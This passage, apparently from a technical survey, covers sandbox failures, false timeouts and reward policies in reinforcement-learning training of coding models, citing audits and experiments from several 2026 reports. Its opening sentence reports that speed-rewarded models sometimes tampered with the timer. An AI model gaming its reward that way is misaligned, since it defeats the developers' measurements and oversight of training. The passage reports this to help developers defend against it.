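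Models rewarded for speed have sometimes tampered with the timer, so developers have to keep the timing code out of the submitted program's reach.

### Faults that developers found in their sandboxes

The highest reported fault rates come from agent training, in which a model runs commands and edits files over many steps. The sandbox has to work throughout, so it has more chances to fail than when it runs a single contest program.

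The KwaiKAT Team describes such a case in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). While training an earlier version of its coding model, the team saw frequent crashes and slow improvement. The team blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. An audit of sampled early attempts then found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

Some of these failures were timeouts caused by nearly full disks. The machines stored many large software images, and at peak times their disks were 95% full. They deleted old files almost continuously, which slowed some sandboxes so much that 6% to 7% of all attempts timed out and became invalid. After the team made the system remove unneeded images earlier, disk use fell to about 60% and invalid attempts fell to below 1%. A separate bug gave some test programs the wrong system settings and reversed the reward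 on another 6% to 7% of samples.

Unlike GRPO, the team's training method does not compare attempts in groups. In GRPO, if 6.5% of attempts failed this way independently, about 42% of groups of eight would contain at least one such failure. The share would be lower if the failures clustered, as they probably do when a disk is full.

After all the repairs, sandbox errors fell from 16% to below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. The team made many changes between the two versions, so the repairs may not explain the whole improvement.

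Pu and colleagues report a similar experience with an agent that operates everyday applications through code. Before they stabilized their servers, training runs stopped improving at a score of about 47. Afterwards, comparable runs reached 73 to 74. The researchers can't tell how much of the gain came from fewer wrong verdicts and how much from fewer lost attempts.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Amazon's service of that name for creating sandboxes, reports a test of known solutions. The researchers took the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and ran each task's reference patch, the code change known to fix the problem. They ran the patches under 16 combinations of settings, including processor share, memory, network access and time zone. For 15 patches (3%), the verdict depended on the settings. Eleven of these failed when the sandbox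 blocked outgoing network traffic, and the other four depended on the number or share of processor cores, so at most four were timing effects. Contest programs don't need a network, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to how often their verdicts would change.

A clearer timing error occurred when a job did not specify a time limit for its tests. Sandman then used its default of 300 seconds, which cut off some test runs of reference patches. Those patches passed when Yan and colleagues allowed 1,800 seconds, the limit their main training runs already used.

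Developers also have to decide how much processor time to reserve for each sandbox. The system behind *INTELLECT-3* aims to put 256 sandboxes on each machine and lets a program use more than its guaranteed share when other sandboxes are idle. This wastes less processor time, but the same program runs more slowly when many programs arrive for testing at once. Yan and colleagues give each sandbox a fixed share, which should make running times steadier. In a sample of 198 sandboxes, however, programs used only 10.5% of the processor time reserved for them.

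One controlled experiment shows that wrongly rejecting correct programs can slow learning, although the rejections were not timeouts. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,200 problems on which an exact comparison with one stored answer rejected known correct solutions. Training on these problems raised a small model's LiveCodeBench score from 25.1% to 27.2% with exact comparison, and to 33.2% with a suitable checker for each problem. On a full set of 26,000 problems, where about one in ten needed such a checker, the scores were 37.2% with exact comparison and 38.2% with suitable checkers.

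These wrong rejections recur on every run, as do false timeouts from too short a limit, so occasional delays on a busy machine may do less harm.

### Deciding who caused a timeout

The developer has to decide whether the program or the machine caused a timeout before choosing how to treat it. Pu and colleagues give zero reward if the model's code contains an infinite loop or uses up its own memory. If a server crashes or runs out of memory because of another task, they remove the attempt from the group. They acknowledge that their system only estimates the cause. A wrong estimate can let bad code escape a penalty or give a good attempt zero reward. They did not record how many attempts they removed, so nobody can check how much this affected training.

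*iCoder-27B* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes hardware designs and code for graphics processors. An AI agent ran most of the model's development. The system retries only after a failure on a fixed list of system faults, and counts every other failure against the model's program. A program therefore cannot escape a penalty just because it failed in an unfamiliar way, but it is also penalized for any machine fault that the list omits.

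CPU time can help show whether a contest program timed out because it was slow or because it was kept waiting. A program that used 2 seconds of CPU time before the judge stopped it was slow on that machine, while one that used only 0.1 seconds over a 10-second wait probably didn't get a chance to run. This doesn't settle every case, because a program that sleeps also uses little CPU time, and a heavily loaded machine increases CPU time.

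A timeout can also hide a memory problem. Zheng and colleagues, who had varied the size of training tests, reran timed-out programs with 100 times the original time limit, and 5% to 14% of them ran out of memory. Some had built very large tables or stored whole search trees. A developer who treats every timeout as a correct but slow program would mislabel these programs.

### What each policy does to the group

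The table uses the earlier group of four correct and four wrong programs, in which one correct program times out because of the machine. Each program's advantage is again its reward minus the mean.

| Policy | Timed-out program | Other three correct programs | Four wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry, and the program passes | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Count the timeout as a failure | −0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
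| Give a timeout −0.2 and a wrong answer 0 | −0.55 | +0.65 | −0.35 |
| Count it as 0 in the mean, but do not train on it | none | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Remove it before calculating the mean | none | +0.571 | −0.429 |

**Counting every timeout as a failure** is the simplest policy, and *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) uses it for Python code that a model runs while solving a problem. Its sandbox stops any call after 10 seconds of wall-clock time and records a failure. This policy penalizes every program that is too slow, but it also penalizes correct programs when the machine causes the delay. These false timeouts mostly affect programs that run close to the limit, so the policy can train a model to write faster code than the problem requires. Yang and colleagues warn that if one type of task depends on a faulty service, the model can also learn to do worse on all tasks of that type.

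A false timeout does more harm when timeouts carry a special penalty. When Pu and colleagues trained a second model to repair software, they gave a reward of −0.2 for a timeout, a crash or a missing patch, and 0 for a patch that failed its tests. They wanted to distinguish attempts that produced nothing to test from those that produced a wrong patch.

**Retrying** gives the best result in the table if the cause of the failure has gone away. Code-A1 makes up to five attempts after an execution failure, with a 60-second wait between them. This gives an overloaded service time to recover but can hold up training for minutes. Retrying programs that simply exceeded the time limit also gives slow programs extra chances to pass. *Orchard* (2026) describes a system for training agents that gives a sandbox more processor time and memory when retrying after it runs out of either. That makes sense for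 an agent's working environment, but in a contest it would let programs exceed the limits.

If all attempts fail, Wang and colleagues give zero reward. They argue that this does no harm because all programs in the group get the same reward, so their advantages are zero. This is true only if the failure affects the whole group. If seven programs get a verdict and one doesn't, the zero usually counts against that program.

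**Discarding the sample** avoids this. *INTELLECT-3* excludes a program from training after any sandbox failure. Pu and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, also remove such samples before calculating the group's mean, so that a false zero doesn't affect the other programs. Yang and colleagues point out that replacing the missing reward with the group's mean instead makes the rewards look less varied. Standard GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the remaining advantages become too large, by about 7% if one reward in eight is missing and 41% if four are.

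Discarding samples works badly if the system mistakes a program's own slowness for a sandbox failure. A brute-force program that times out on a large test should get a negative advantage. If the system discards it instead, the model isn't discouraged from writing such programs, and the large test loses much of its purpose. Yang and colleagues stop a training run when too many samples have no verdict, which limits the damage from a broken service.

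### Dropping problems and testing known solutions

Some developers try to prevent false timeouts by running known solutions before training and dropping the problems whose solutions fail. For *Code-R1*, Liu and Zhang (2025) kept 10,000 of the 26,000 problems in the TACO dataset after checking them in their own sandbox. They name wrong tests, unsolvable problem statements and differences between execution environments as sources of noise, and warn that running many programs at once can cause timeouts. They don't say how many of the 16,000 dropped problems had each fault.

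Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 LeetCode problems raised its LiveCodeBench score from 24.0% to 28.6%. With the 10,000 checked TACO problems added, the score was 29.7%. No model was trained on the unchecked problems for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the checking helped.

Dropping every problem whose reference solution times out removes the computationally demanding ones. Suppose a problem has a contest limit of 5 seconds, and its reference solution takes 3 seconds on the largest test but 6 on a machine half as fast. A developer using that slower machine with a fixed 4-second limit would drop the problem, although nothing is wrong with it. A problem with only tiny tests would stay because its reference solution finishes almost instantly, but most slow programs would also finish those tests in time. This filter can therefore make the remaining dataset worse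 at rejecting slow algorithms. Resetting the limit for the new machine before filtering avoids much of the problem.

Mistral's developers may have lost large tests in a similar way. They ran the collected solutions on all available tests and discarded the tests on which too few solutions agreed. The discarded tests could include some on which many solutions timed out.

Known solutions are also useful during training. The health checks in Code-A1 run every 30 seconds and restart a service that has stopped working, but a service can respond and still be slow. Running a reference solution with a known running time would reveal this, provided the developer compares its time with the usual one and doesn't just check that it passes. On a machine running at a third of its usual speed, a solution that normally takes 0.5 seconds would still pass a 2-second limit, but a correct program that normally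 takes 1.5 seconds would fail.

A known bad solution can test for the opposite error, accepting code that should fail. Before training, Yan and colleagues check that each task's reference patch passes and that an empty patch, which changes nothing, fails. The empty patch passed on two of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Contest judges already require an equivalent check, in which a solution known to be too slow must time out.

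Yan and colleagues also ran one of the few controlled comparisons, with six pairs of training runs. In each pair, one run used the original grading system and the other used a modified system with checked tasks, reused sandboxes and added access controls. Models trained with the modified system solved 46.1% of held-out tasks on average, compared with 48.4% for those trained with the original. The check had removed three of the 89 training tasks, but because the other changes were made at the same time, the experiment can't show whether removing those tasks lowered the score.
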